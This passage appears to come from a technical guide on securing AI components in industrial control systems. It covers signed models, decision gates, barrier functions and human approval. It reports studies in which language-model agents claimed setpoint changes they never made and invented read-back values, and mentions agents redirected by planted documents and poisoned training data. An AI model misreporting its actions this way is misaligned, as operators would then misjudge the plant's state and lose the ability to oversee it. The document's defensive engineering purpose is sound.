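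The owner chooses a target level for each zone and conduit. The assessors work out the worst consequence of an attack and who might attempt it, estimate the risk, and compare it with the risk the owner will tolerate. The target is the level of protection that would reduce the risk to what the owner will tolerate. The standard requires a risk assessment but doesn't impose one formula, so two competent teams may choose different targets. The assessors then compare the target with the capability level, which is what a product can provide if properly configured, and with the achieved level, which is what the installed system provides. A PLC capable of level 3 achieves much less with its default password. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that many of the devices in the summer's attacks on US water systems had default passwords or none.

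At full inflow, each minute of delay adds 3.6 m³ of water to the tank. If the water is clean and a working safety system would stop the pump, security level 2 might be enough for the AI's zone. Level 3 would be easier to justify if the tank held solvent or supplied a hospital. The target can also vary within a zone, because the standard groups its requirements under seven headings, including system integrity and data confidentiality. The tank's level reading must be accurate but hardly needs to be confidential.

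Attackers' use of AI makes it harder to choose between levels 2 and 3. The levels differ partly in how much industrial knowledge they assume an attacker has, and at Monterrey a language model supplied some of that knowledge. Owners who chose level 2 because their likely attackers knew nothing about PLCs should probably reconsider.

### Data out, models in

The safest way to give an AI component plant data is for the plant to send it. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the joint guidance behind the earlier table of AI uses, encourages designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI persistent access to it. A firewall can enforce this, as can a data diode, whose hardware carries data in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the computer at the receiving end of a diode can't use that link to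 enter the OT network.

One-way flow suits training and advice, but not an AI that controls the tank from outside, because its commands have to get in. Most of the deployments in the SANS survey that can write to control systems do so through the cloud, and a strict one-way rule would stop them from working.

One solution is to separate training from operation. The tank's inference server runs inside the plant, and the historian sends a copy of its records out through a data diode for training. Only a new model file has to come back, perhaps every few months. The copy outside still needs protection. CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operating data to plan more targeted damage, and the tank's records would show them the hours when nobody draws water.

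Staff could carry the new model in by hand, but that isn't necessarily safe. In the SANS survey, 24 per cent of respondents named removable media such as USB drives as a way into their networks, up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The plant needs a way to check the file however it arrives.

### Signed model files

A digital signature lets the inference server check that a model file hasn't changed since it was signed. The signer's software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and uses a private key to produce a signature from it. When the server loads the file, it recalculates the hash and uses the matching public key to check the signature against it. If even one number in the file has changed, the check fails and the server rejects the file. It then either keeps the last approved model or leaves the tank to the fallback controller.

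The signature has to cover any separate settings files as well as the model's parameters. For example, if an attacker changed the scaling factor for the level reading from 1 to 0.85, the AI would treat a level of 4 m as 3.4 m, even though the model was intact. The signed package should also include a version number that the server checks. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old model with a known fault, and its signature would still be valid.

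The private signing key must be kept off the update server, since an intruder who finds it there can sign anything. A plant can also require two signatures, one from the supplier and one that its own engineers add after testing. An attacker who breaks into the supplier would then also need the plant's key to install a model at the plant.

A signature shows who approved a file and that the file hasn't changed since, but not that the model is good. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the engineers will sign the poisoned model in good faith. If the server checks the signature only when it loads the model, anyone who can alter the server's memory can still change the model afterwards, which is one reason to give the server its own zone.

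### Separate identities for AI services

The inference server should have its own account, with permission to read the level and demand and to write the inflow. If it shared the operators' account, staff couldn't tell from the logs whether a person or the AI had changed the inflow, and they couldn't block the AI without locking themselves out.

Separate accounts matter even more for language-model agents. An agent that uses an engineer's account can do whatever the engineer can, including reprogramming the PLC, and so can anyone who plants an instruction in a document the agent reads. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* cites a 2025 IBM study in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications. Of those, 97 per cent lacked proper access controls for AI. The breaches were in business systems, so the figures are weak evidence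 of how often such breaches happen in plants.

CISA's 2026 guide also advises against any direct link between the office's identity system and the plant's. Without that link, an intruder who steals an office administrator's password can't use it to create an account in OT.

### Bills of materials and supplier terms

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, so that when somebody finds a flaw in a library, the owner can look up which systems contain that library. CISA's guidance sets the same minimum contents for software that includes AI as for any other software, and refers to G7 work on possible additions. For the tank's model, a useful bill would also name any pre-trained model it started from, the training records and their dates, the settings file and the hash of each file. Two plants could then compare bills to find any shared component that an attacker could use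 against both. Older equipment rarely comes with a bill, and a bill cannot show whether somebody falsified the training records it names.

The contract with the supplier has to cover what engineers can't check. CISA advises owners to demand details of every AI feature in a product and where its models run. Suppliers should also warn customers when they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This goes beyond the usual duty to disclose security flaws, since a model can recommend overfilling a tank without any flaw in the software.

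The guidance also says contracts should specify when AI features can be turned on or off, and leave control of this to the operator. Some OT devices come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, so a buyer should find out before signing whether the device works properly without it. On the tank, switching off the AI means handing control of the inflow to the fallback controller, and staff should try this before they have to rely on it.

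Suppliers often want remote access to maintain what they sell. At an event described in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the access-control company Appgate said that owners should assume a contractor's device is already compromised, route the session through an intermediary, record it and be able to end it at once. Dimachkie has a commercial interest in this advice, but CISA's guide gives similar advice and strongly recommends a jump host, a hardened computer that serves as the only entrance for remote users.

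### Zero trust in a plant

That guide is mainly about zero trust, an approach in which being inside the network is not enough to give a user or device access. The system keeps checking identity and context, and its designers assume an intruder has already got in. Office networks have been moving towards zero trust for years, but CISA and its partners call the blanket use of office methods in OT "neither reasonable nor feasible".

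They mostly give the familiar reasons of continuous operation, old equipment and commands with deadlines. The guide adds that many old devices can't verify a user or keep useful logs, that an ordinary network scan may take a device offline, and that isolating a suspect system can disrupt a critical process.

The guide therefore has engineers compile the inventory mostly by listening to network traffic. Remote users must give a second proof of identity at a jump host because the old PLC behind it can't require one. Emergency accounts let operators in when normal access controls fail, and the plant strictly audits their use. Each zone should be able to keep its critical functions running without outside networks.

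The guide generally prioritizes signing messages over encrypting them. For the tank, it matters more that an inflow command is genuine than that it is secret. If a certificate expires, a signed but unencrypted command is still readable, so the plant can keep running. The exception is traffic into and out of the control network, which the guide recommends encrypting.

The April guide has no advice on AI. In October the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued an information sheet for owners of national security, military and defence-industry networks, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*. The sheet lists 84 activities, and ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* reports that 26 of them are high-impact steps that organisations can take now. MeriTalk's *DOD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* describes an earlier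 Pentagon list of 105 activities, of which 84 are the minimum target. The NSA's 84 probably come from that list, in which case its main addition is a set of priorities.

ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also warned that AI in OT creates new risks and openings for attack, and that adversaries use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. These are reasons to adopt zero trust, but the press accounts mention no control designed for AI components.

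### Whether these controls are enough

Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation (ISA), told Food Engineering that plants following ISA/IEC 62443 "should have little risk from embedded AI". The reasoning is that the conduits between zones carry only permitted traffic, so an AI feature's attempts to communicate outside its zone will fail.

Peter Thermos of the security company Palindrome Technologies is less confident. In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?* (2026), he argues that a system can satisfy important security controls and still give unsafe or misleading recommendations, for example because its data is stale or the plant has changed since training. He doesn't mention Reynolds. Both regard ISA/IEC 62443 as the foundation, so they disagree only about how much more is needed.

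Suppose the tank's AI runs a correctly signed model, and the level sensor reads 0.6 m too low, as in the earlier example of overnight filling, but this time only because it has drifted out of calibration. The signature is valid when the server loads the model. The AI's account has permission to read the level and write the inflow, and both values travel through the right conduit. ISA/IEC 62443 also requires systems to validate their inputs, but a reading of 3.4 m is ordinary for this tank. As before, the AI overfills the tank until the safety instrumented system stops the pump, even though no security control has failed.

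Reynolds's argument doesn't cover this case, because nothing tried to leave the zone. It works much better against an intruder in the office network or an AI feature that contacts its supplier's cloud. Reynolds may have meant only those cases, since the article is about who can reach plant data. But the argument doesn't cover every intruder either. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File*, an opinion piece, points out that a plant has to let its engineering workstation program the controllers, so an attacker who takes over the workstation can use a permitted path. An attacker who takes over the tank's inference server can do the same.

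Thermos is right that dealing with drift requires evidence about the model's behaviour, which network controls don't provide. When demand changes, the AI's forecast is wrong even though every reading is correct and every signature is valid. Reynolds could reply that a bad sensor also misleads a PID loop, and that functional safety exists partly to deal with this. That is a fair answer for bad sensors but not for drift, because a PID loop doesn't forecast.

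Testing the model in advance, as Thermos proposes, wouldn't reveal the faulty sensor either. It could show how the AI behaves when the level reading is too low, but detecting the error once the AI is running requires a second source of information about the level. The security controls do help staff find the cause. If the model's signature is valid and the sensor's messages are signed too, which is rare in OT, staff can largely rule out an altered file or network tampering and send somebody to look at the sensor.

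## Checking each decision before it reaches the machine

When a miscalibrated sensor made the AI overfill the tank, every signature and permission was valid, but those controls don't test the inflow command itself. A decision gate, which is independent of the AI, checks each output and admits, limits or refuses it before it takes effect. The gate doesn't have to identify why a command is wrong, so one rule can stop a command from an altered model, one based on a planted document and one produced by an honest mistake. However, the gate needs correct information about the plant, and a sensor that gives the AI a false reading may give the gate the same one.

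### What a gate does

For the tank, the gate receives the AI's requested inflow and the current level. It checks the request, sends the PLC the original request, a reduced one or none at all, and logs the decision. It should run in the PLC or elsewhere in the control zone, so that an attacker who takes over the inference server does not also control the gate. It also has to finish within the loop's cycle time, which favours simple arithmetic. A second language model would be a poor gate, because according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT.

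When the gate refuses a request, the pump still needs a command. The gate can change the request to the nearest acceptable value, keep the last command it admitted, return the request to the AI for another attempt, or hand over to the fallback controller. Keeping the last command can be dangerous. For example, if the gate admitted full inflow at 4.1 m and refuses it at 4.2 m, keeping the last command leaves the pump at full inflow.

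Designers can combine these responses. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), language-model agents propose recovery plans after a fault, and fixed rules check each plan against interlocks, operating limits and what the process can physically do. If a plan fails the check, the agents try again, and if no plan passes, a safety fallback takes over.

By 2018, Google was checking an AI's cooling decisions twice before applying them in a data centre. Its sister company DeepMind described the system that year. The AI ran in the cloud, read the data centre's sensors every five minutes and chose the cooling settings. Software in the cloud checked each instruction against constraints that the operators had defined, and the data centre's own control system then checked it against a separate set. The second check protects the cooling plant even if somebody alters an instruction on its way from the cloud.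 DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent.

The approach later spread beyond Google's buildings. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues reported savings of about 9 and 13 per cent at two commercial sites. By 2026 researchers were applying similar checks to language-model agents.

### Range and rate limits

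The simplest gate compares each request with fixed limits. For the tank, a range limit would allow any inflow from 0 to 0.06 m³/s. It would reject nonsensical values, such as a negative inflow, but would still allow the maximum inflow when the tank is nearly full.

A rate limit restricts how fast the command can change. Suppose the AI may raise the inflow by at most 0.01 m³/s each minute. Starting from zero, the inflow reaches its maximum at the beginning of the sixth minute. If nobody is drawing water, a tank at 3 m then passes its level limit after 400 seconds instead of 250, which gives staff two and a half more minutes but doesn't prevent overfilling.

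Process plants have a standard interface for these checks. NAMUR's recommendation NE 194, dated November 2024, covers external advanced process control (APC) software that writes to a plant's control system. It specifies configurable limits on values and on how fast they change, as well as freeze times, presumably to catch a reading that has stopped changing. A watchdog monitors whether the software is still available, and fallback logic takes over when the software switches off. These checks are better at catching faults than attacks, since an attacker can choose a harmful command that stays within every limit.

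Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, put stricter limits around language-model agents on a working plant, an air-handling system that keeps a test chamber very dry. Every command went through the same safety layer, which checked in order:

1. whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint in this run
2. whether the value was within its permitted range
3. whether a person had changed something recently
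4. whether the change respected limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and waiting time.

The layer then wrote the value to the PLC, read it back and logged the command. Over 14 runs, it refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint the agent did not have permission to change, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one exceeded the step limit. The agents still brought the dew point or temperature into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

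The 41 per cent refusal rate is probably higher than an operator would see in normal use, because Joo and Kim deliberately didn't tell the agents which setpoint they could change or what its limits were. The agents had to learn this from the refusals. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. The agents had a sensible reason to try it, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting it together with the supply-air temperature.

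The log mattered as much as the limits. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they hadn't made. In one, an agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, four with invented read-back values. The layer's log was correct, but an operator who relied on the agent's account would have been wrong about the state of the plant.

### Verification of request

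Joo and Kim's agents wrote to named setpoints. Optimisation software outside the control system may have only a goal to work from, and the plant's operator may not want to reveal which valve does what. NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) was designed for this kind of software. NAMUR describes it as a second communication channel that carries data out of a plant without affecting the existing automation. The recommendation NE 178, which NAMUR dates to 10 March 2025, adds a controlled path back into the plant, called verification of request.

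Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* lists five processing steps. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, explain what each involves, based on the draft:

1. Authentication and authorisation establish who sent the request and whether the sender has permission.
2. Verification tests the request against true-or-false conditions that the plant owner has written.
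3. Mapping translates a general request, such as "stop the water supply", into a change to a particular variable in the control system.
4. Acceptance checks whether the plant is ready, for instance whether any staff who need to be present are there.
5. Mapping verification checks whether the translated change is needed and possible. If a request involves several changes and one is impossible, the system rejects all of them.

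The sender receives feedback on the request's progress without learning how the plant works inside.

Pakala and Diedrich built a prototype around a single water tank. The outside software could make only two requests, to open or close the inlet valve. Before closing the valve, the prototype read the water level and refused the request if the level was below the midpoint between the tank's upper and lower thresholds, because the supply might not come back. This check prevents the tank from running dry, but preventing overfilling would need a different condition. The five steps tell engineers when to test a request, but the owner still has to work out which physical conditions make the request safe.

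The procedure seems best suited to an optimiser that changes a setpoint occasionally, because passing every valve movement through several servers would probably take too long in a fast loop. Implementation appears to be at an early stage. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International's *Call for Experts* (2025) sought members for a new working group to develop verification of request further, with registration open until January 2026.

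### Simplex and the fallback controller

A stronger gate checks whether the fallback controller could still correct the effects of each command. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in the 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-assurance control subsystem and a high-performance one.

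*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies this architecture to deep learning. A high-performance learned controller normally runs the system, without any guarantee of safety, and a simple safe controller can take over. A monitor decides which is in charge, using a switching rule that engineers must design separately for each system.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains that the monitor only needs to check whether the system will stay in a state from which the safe controller can keep it stable. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside that region and allows every other command. It doesn't have to determine whether a command is correct, and there may be no test for that. If an unreliable program sorts a list, another program can quickly check that the list is in order,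 but nobody can say for certain that a particular valve opening is the right one.

Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. When the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

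Sha says that for this to work, engineers must verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, that the simple controller always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the faults the designers have allowed for. Engineers should prove such properties of the gate's own software during testing, before installation.

### The rule for the tank

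The tank's fallback controller needs 60 seconds to shut the inflow. In the worst case, the AI fails just after the gate has admitted a request, water keeps entering at the requested rate for the full 60 seconds, and nobody draws any. The gate should therefore admit a request only if the tank would still be within its limit at the end of that minute:

h + 60q ÷ 10 ≤ 4.5

Here h is the measured level in metres, q is the requested inflow in m³/s and 10 is the floor area in m².

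| Measured level | Requested inflow | Level after 60 seconds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 m | 0.06 m³/s | 4.46 m | Admit |
| 4.2 m | 0.06 m³/s | 4.56 m | Refuse, and cut to 0.05 m³/s |
| 4.4 m | 0.06 m³/s | 4.76 m | Refuse, and cut to about 0.017 m³/s |

The reduced value is the largest inflow that satisfies the rule. At 4.2 m, the tank has 0.3 m left, so the gate allows 0.3 × 10 ÷ 60 = 0.05 m³/s. A pure Simplex design would switch the pump to the fallback controller at this point instead of reducing the request.

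The gate must repeat the test as the level rises. The request it admits at 4.1 m becomes too large about seven seconds later, when the level passes 4.14 m. If the gate tests once a second, the level can rise by up to 6 mm between tests, so engineers would use 61 seconds in the rule instead of 60.

### Control barrier functions

The tank is easy because one level and one inflow describe it. On a distillation column, several valves affect several temperatures, pressures and levels at once. Control barrier functions extend the same kind of rule to such systems. Engineers define a safety margin, a number that is positive inside the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. The gate then requires that the margin never shrink faster than a fixed fraction of itself per second:

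rate of change of margin ≥ −k × margin

The system can move quickly while it is far from the limit, must slow down as it gets closer, and can't move outwards once it gets there. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that a controller keeps the system in the safe region if it satisfies a condition of this type and its output varies smoothly enough. The paper uses a reciprocal form of the function, which grows without bound near the edge of the region instead of falling to zero.

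On the tank, the margin is 4.5 − h. With no outflow, the margin shrinks at q ÷ 10 metres per second. If k is 1/60 per second, the condition becomes:

q ÷ 10 ≤ (4.5 − h) ÷ 60

Multiplying both sides by 60 and moving h to the left gives h + 60q ÷ 10 ≤ 4.5, the rule the gate already uses. The fallback calculation and the barrier condition give the same limit because k is 1 divided by the time the fallback controller needs.

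When a request breaks the condition, the gate searches for the closest permitted command. *Characterizing Safety* (2019) describes doing this with a quadratic program, a calculation that here minimises the squared distance between the requested and corrected commands. There is at most one solution, and under certain conditions it changes continuously as the plant's state changes, so the valve doesn't jump.

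With one pump, the permitted value closest to 0.06 m³/s at 4.2 m is 0.05 m³/s. If two pumps fill the tank and the AI requests 0.04 from one and 0.02 from the other, the total is still 0.01 too high. The smallest change takes 0.005 from each pump, which leaves 0.035 and 0.015.

The pump or valve must be able to make the correction in time. At 4.14 m and full inflow, the condition requires the inflow to start falling by 0.001 m³/s every second. A valve that closes evenly over 60 seconds is just fast enough. With a slower valve, engineers would need a smaller k, and the gate would start to reduce the inflow at a lower level.

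Both approaches have known weaknesses. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out that safety filters, which correct commands by optimisation at runtime, can introduce chattering, in which the command switches rapidly back and forth. Simplex avoids this but restricts the AI to the region from which engineers have shown the fallback controller can recover. That region is often smaller than the truly safe one. For mobile robots, Jäger and colleagues enlarge it by choosing among several fallback controllers according to current conditions.

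A filter can also cause a system to stop in the wrong place. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) addresses this problem. For example, a robot might stop safely in front of an obstacle instead of going round it, and never reach its destination.

Engineers also need equations for the process, or a substitute for them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) trained neural networks to act as the filter in simulated tasks with more than 40 measurements and no equations. One such filter greatly reduced safety violations during training but had no formal guarantee. That may be acceptable in a simulation, but a plant that used such a filter would be relying on one learned component to check another.

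### When the gate has the wrong level

Suppose the tank's level sensor reads 0.2 m too low, showing 4.1 m when the real level is 4.3 m. The gate applies its rule correctly to that reading, calculates 4.46 m and admits full inflow. If the AI then fails and the fallback controller takes its 60 seconds, the real level reaches 4.66 m. If nothing fails, the gate keeps reducing the inflow as its rule requires, but the real level still rises slowly towards 4.7 m.

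An error in the process model has a similar effect. Suppose the plant installs a larger pump that delivers 0.08 m³/s when the command is 0.06, and nobody updates the gate. Even with a correct reading of 4.1 m, the level could reach 4.58 m before the fallback controller stops the inflow.

A gate therefore depends on accurate measurements and an accurate process model. The theory of barrier functions partly allows for errors in these. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which a system subject to disturbances stays within a relaxed version of the safe region. Engineers who know how large the errors can be can also set the gate's limit lower. If the tank's sensor could be wrong by up to 0.2 m, a limit of 4.3 m in the gate would keep the real level from exceeding 4.5 m. This margin may not be enough if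 an attacker falsifies the reading, because the false reading could be wrong by more than 0.2 m.

A second, independent level sensor helps with both faults and attacks. If it correctly shows 4.3 m, and the gate uses the higher of the two readings, the gate cuts the request to about 0.033 m³/s. To prevent the tank from running dry, the gate would have to use the lower reading. The second sensor should have its own transmitter and path to the gate, since otherwise one fault or intruder could affect both readings. The gate can act cautiously without knowing which sensor is wrong, although staff still have to find out.

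The safety instrumented system shares no equipment with the gate or the PLC, so it can stop the pump when both are working from a false level reading. It also needs no process model. Its protection is blunt, though, because it stops the water supply instead of correcting the inflow. Engineers would normally set the gate's limit somewhat below the level at which the safety system trips. If the gate's limit were higher, the AI could cause a shutdown with commands that the gate had allowed.

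### A gate on a simulated distillation column

The most detailed figures on how a gate behaves with an AI supervisor come from a simulation in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026). A language model proposed purity targets for a distillation column every five minutes, while ordinary controllers moved the valves. For each proposal, the gate copied the column's current state and ran the copy forward 30 minutes. It then tested the result against nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment limits. If any failed, the gate substituted the last target it had accepted.

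The main test covered four operating points, five scenarios and ten repetitions of each. The gate examined 1,839 proposals and refused 590:

| Result of the refusal | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a harmful proposal with a better target | 318 |
| Replaced the specified target with itself, so nothing changed | 221 |
| Ended the run, because there was no earlier accepted target | 51 |

Of these 590 refusals, 534 had the same cause. The specified purity of the top product and the gate's upper limit for it were both exactly 99 per cent. After a disturbance, the ordinary controllers let the purity settle less than a tenth of a percentage point above the target. The gate treated this as a violation and refused even a proposal to keep the specified purity. At one operating point, the first proposal failed in all 50 runs, and none of them could start.

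Only 56 refusals had any other trigger, so at least 262 of the 318 useful refusals came from the same badly placed limit, which makes the total less impressive. The gate improved control in those runs, but largely as a by-product. Rosenthal recommends setting the target slightly inside the limit but hasn't yet tested this.

The results also provide little evidence of how the gate would perform with faulty sensors or a wrong model. The gate made its predictions with an exact copy of the simulated column, so its measurements and process model were perfect. Rosenthal reports that the gate intercepted every violation, but explains that this follows from the study's definition, which uses the gate's own prediction to decide what counts as a violation.

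### Safe commands that add up to harm

Rosenthal's study also shows how a series of acceptable commands can do harm. At one operating point, the flow into the column rose by 20 per cent and the purity began to fall. In six of ten runs without the gate, the language model treated the disturbed state as the new specification and moved its targets to match the falling purity, which let the purity fall further.

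With the gate in place, the early proposals in this drift passed all nine tests because each would have been harmless if the model had then stopped. The gate intervened only when the predicted purity crossed a limit. This limited the damage, reducing the 95th percentile of accumulated purity error from 11.46 to 0.77. But by then the last accepted target, which the gate used as its substitute, had also drifted, and no run that Rosenthal checked returned to the specification within the hour.

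When Rosenthal added one instruction to the prompt to clarify what the specification was, drifting runs fell from six in ten to none. Rosenthal tested this with only one language model, but the result suggests that it is better to correct a misunderstanding of the goal in the AI than to rely on the gate to contain it.

The tank's rule protects against gradual overfilling because the gate measures the current level before each decision, but it doesn't protect the pump. An AI could switch between full inflow and none every few seconds, satisfy the rule each time, and still wear out the motor. To prevent this, the gate would have to keep a count, such as pump starts per hour. Joo and Kim's hourly and cumulative limits serve the same purpose.

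### What a gate costs

The gate reduces the tank's efficiency only slightly. It allows full inflow up to 4.14 m and slows filling above that level. If nobody draws water, filling from 4.14 m to 4.44 m takes about 108 seconds with the gate and 50 seconds without it. This delay would hardly affect an optimiser that plans to use cheap electricity overnight.

Needless refusals are a larger problem. The rule assumes zero outflow. If users are drawing 0.02 m³/s when the level is 4.2 m, full inflow is safe because it would raise the level to only 4.44 m after 60 seconds, but the gate still refuses the request. Engineers could add the measured outflow to the rule, but the gate would then depend on another reading, and an attacker who inflated that reading could get a dangerous request admitted.

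Tight limits can also prevent the AI from doing its job. In Joo and Kim's plant, the permitted range of supply-air temperatures would have allowed the chamber to warm by about 1°C. The cumulative limit reduced this to about 0.5°C, less than the 0.6°C rise the agents were asked to produce. They could still succeed because the target band was wide enough, but in one run an agent kept requesting more after reaching the limit, and the test ended after five refusals in a row. If a gate refuses too often in normal production, staff will be tempted to loosen its limits or bypass it.

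Frequent refusals may also mean that the AI is the wrong tool. When Rosenthal's column only had to be held on target against disturbances, the ungated language model's error was about ten times that of a conventional optimising controller. The model did much better than that controller at moving the column to its target from unusual starting conditions. A gate can limit the harm when the model handles disturbances, but it would be better to leave that job to the conventional controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control. One threshold could be based on the number of recent refusals, which would be easy to measure.

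### A gate for an AI that defends the plant

Plants may also need to check the decisions of security AI before they take effect. An AI that cuts a network link in response to a suspected intruder could stop production, just as an intruder could. In *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (October 2026), Ghanem proposes restricting such an AI to a list of pre-approved actions. A reinforcement-learning policy estimates how likely an attack is and selects an action from the list, such as recording remote sessions or setting up decoy files.

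Each catalogue entry specifies which equipment the action affects, its side effects, how long it may last, who must approve it and how to undo it. "Increase passive logging on the Cell 2 gateway for 30 minutes" is specific enough for the catalogue, but "Block suspicious traffic" would also need to specify the protocol, the devices, the duration and the approval needed.

A safety shield, separate from the learned policy, then checks the selected action against hard rules, such as bans on active scanning of fragile PLCs and unauthorised changes to safety instrumented systems. If an action fails the check, the shield substitutes a harmless one, such as leaving the defences as they are. Training also penalises unsafe choices, but Ghanem doesn't rely on this, because a penalty discourages unsafe actions without ruling them out.

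All the results come from simulation. Ghanem modelled a factory with 74 networked assets, 12 of them PLCs, and ran 1,000 attack episodes. Attackers reached the physical process in 24.7 per cent of episodes with fixed defences, 7.1 per cent with defences that reacted to preset thresholds, and 3.3 per cent with the learned policy. The learned policy also produced 11 false alarms a day, compared with 22 for the threshold-based defences.

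These figures don't measure how much the shield contributes, because every strategy in the comparison obeyed the same hard safety rules. They also depend on reliable monitoring data and on attacks similar to those in training. Even under these conditions, containing an attacker took an average of 90 minutes from their first action. That might be fast enough against an intruder still moving through the office network, but the tank can pass its limit in 250 seconds, so it would still need its own gate.

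Ghanem recommends starting with the AI in advisory mode and automating only passive, reversible actions such as extra logging. Actions with a large effect on the plant would still need a person's approval unless staff had authorised them in advance for a particular emergency.

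## Human approval and the limits on an AI's authority

A person who approves an AI's decisions can consider things that no gate measures. For example, an operator may refuse a change that satisfies every rule because they know a contractor is about to close a pipe downstream. But approval protects the plant only if the person could realistically have refused, and clicking "accept" without checking does little more than record consent.

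### What approval requires

Suppose the tank's AI, in advisory mode, recommends raising the level from 3 m to 4 m before the morning peak. The operator needs enough time to check the recommendation before it goes out of date. They also need a source of information independent of the AI, such as a second level gauge, because a false reading that misled the AI will probably appear on the AI's screen too. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other sources, including vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

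The operator must know the tank well enough to notice that 4 m is an odd target for a public holiday, when demand is low. They must also be free to refuse it. If managers require a written reason for every refusal but not for acceptances, operators will learn to accept.

The plant also needs a rule for recommendations that the operator doesn't answer. If they take effect after two minutes, the operator has only a veto, which fails whenever the operator is busy with something else.

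### How much time a person has

In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper from Norway's Halden Project, which studies nuclear control rooms, Bye (2026) points out that people who use AI for maintenance have more time to analyse its implications than operators who control a plant live. The difference can be large, as three decisions on the tank show.

| Decision | Time to decide | What a person can check | Is approval practical? |
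|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a pump bearing this month | Up to 30 days | Vibration, repair history, the bearing itself | Yes |
| Raise the setpoint from 3 m to 4 m | 15 minutes | Second gauge, expected demand, planned work | Yes, if requests are rare |
| Stop full inflow at 4 m | 23 seconds | One or two numbers on a screen | No |

The 30 days match an example in CISA's guidance, in which an AI predicts generator failures a month ahead. CISA warns there that staff may replace equipment too early, which mostly wastes money. A missed fault is more serious, and Bye notes that maintenance can introduce hidden weaknesses that affect safety later.

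Suppose a proper check of a setpoint change takes five minutes. If an AI revises one tank's setpoint every 15 minutes, the operator spends 20 minutes of each hour on checks. With three such tanks, checks take the whole hour, and the operator would have to skip some to do any other work, even though each request allowed enough time for its own check.

In the last case, the AI has wrongly chosen full inflow while nobody is drawing water. The level would reach the limit in 83 seconds. Subtracting the fallback controller's 60 seconds leaves 23 seconds to notice the problem, check it and act.

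The tank is also fairly slow. In a loop that issues a command every second, an operator would have to approve 3,600 commands an hour. Approval was practical at Yokkaichi because the column needed adjusting only about every 15 minutes.

### Loss of skill

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the remaining human work harder. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises the reasons. Automation introduces designers' errors, and operators lose skills they no longer use and are left with passive monitoring, which people do badly. Yet they have to take over when the automation fails, often when the process is hardest to control.

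Lack of manual practice affects approval as well as emergencies. An operator who hasn't filled the tank by hand for a year may no longer have a feel for how quickly the level rises, and so may not see that a request is dangerous.

*The Psychology of Learning from Machines* also cites a Wharton study of students who practised with generative AI. They did better than their peers during practice but 17 per cent worse in exams without the AI. The figure doesn't transfer directly to experienced operators, who risk losing a skill they already have rather than failing to learn one. It may be a better guide to operators who join a plant after the AI has taken over. Bye raises the same worry about a generation of operators who have only ever monitored.

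Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators a random mixture of good and bad advice to keep them alert. This would be risky on a live plant, but on a training simulator managers could use it to measure the share of bad recommendations that operators refuse. Regular practice at manual control would help to keep that share high.

### Automation bias

People with the necessary skill may still approve too readily. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency, a tendency to rely on automated advice, from bias, a tendency to adopt it without independent verification. They explained both by how people allocate attention. For example, an operator with five screens to watch will tend to neglect the one a machine seems to be handling.

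This leads to errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice (such as accepting a setpoint that is too high for the tank), and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the aid didn't flag (such as a leak). *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* describes research by Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect aid performed worse than people with no aid.

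The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The participants were not plant operators, but the result suggests the simple precaution of making a recommendation as easy to refuse as to accept.

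### An experiment with airline pilots

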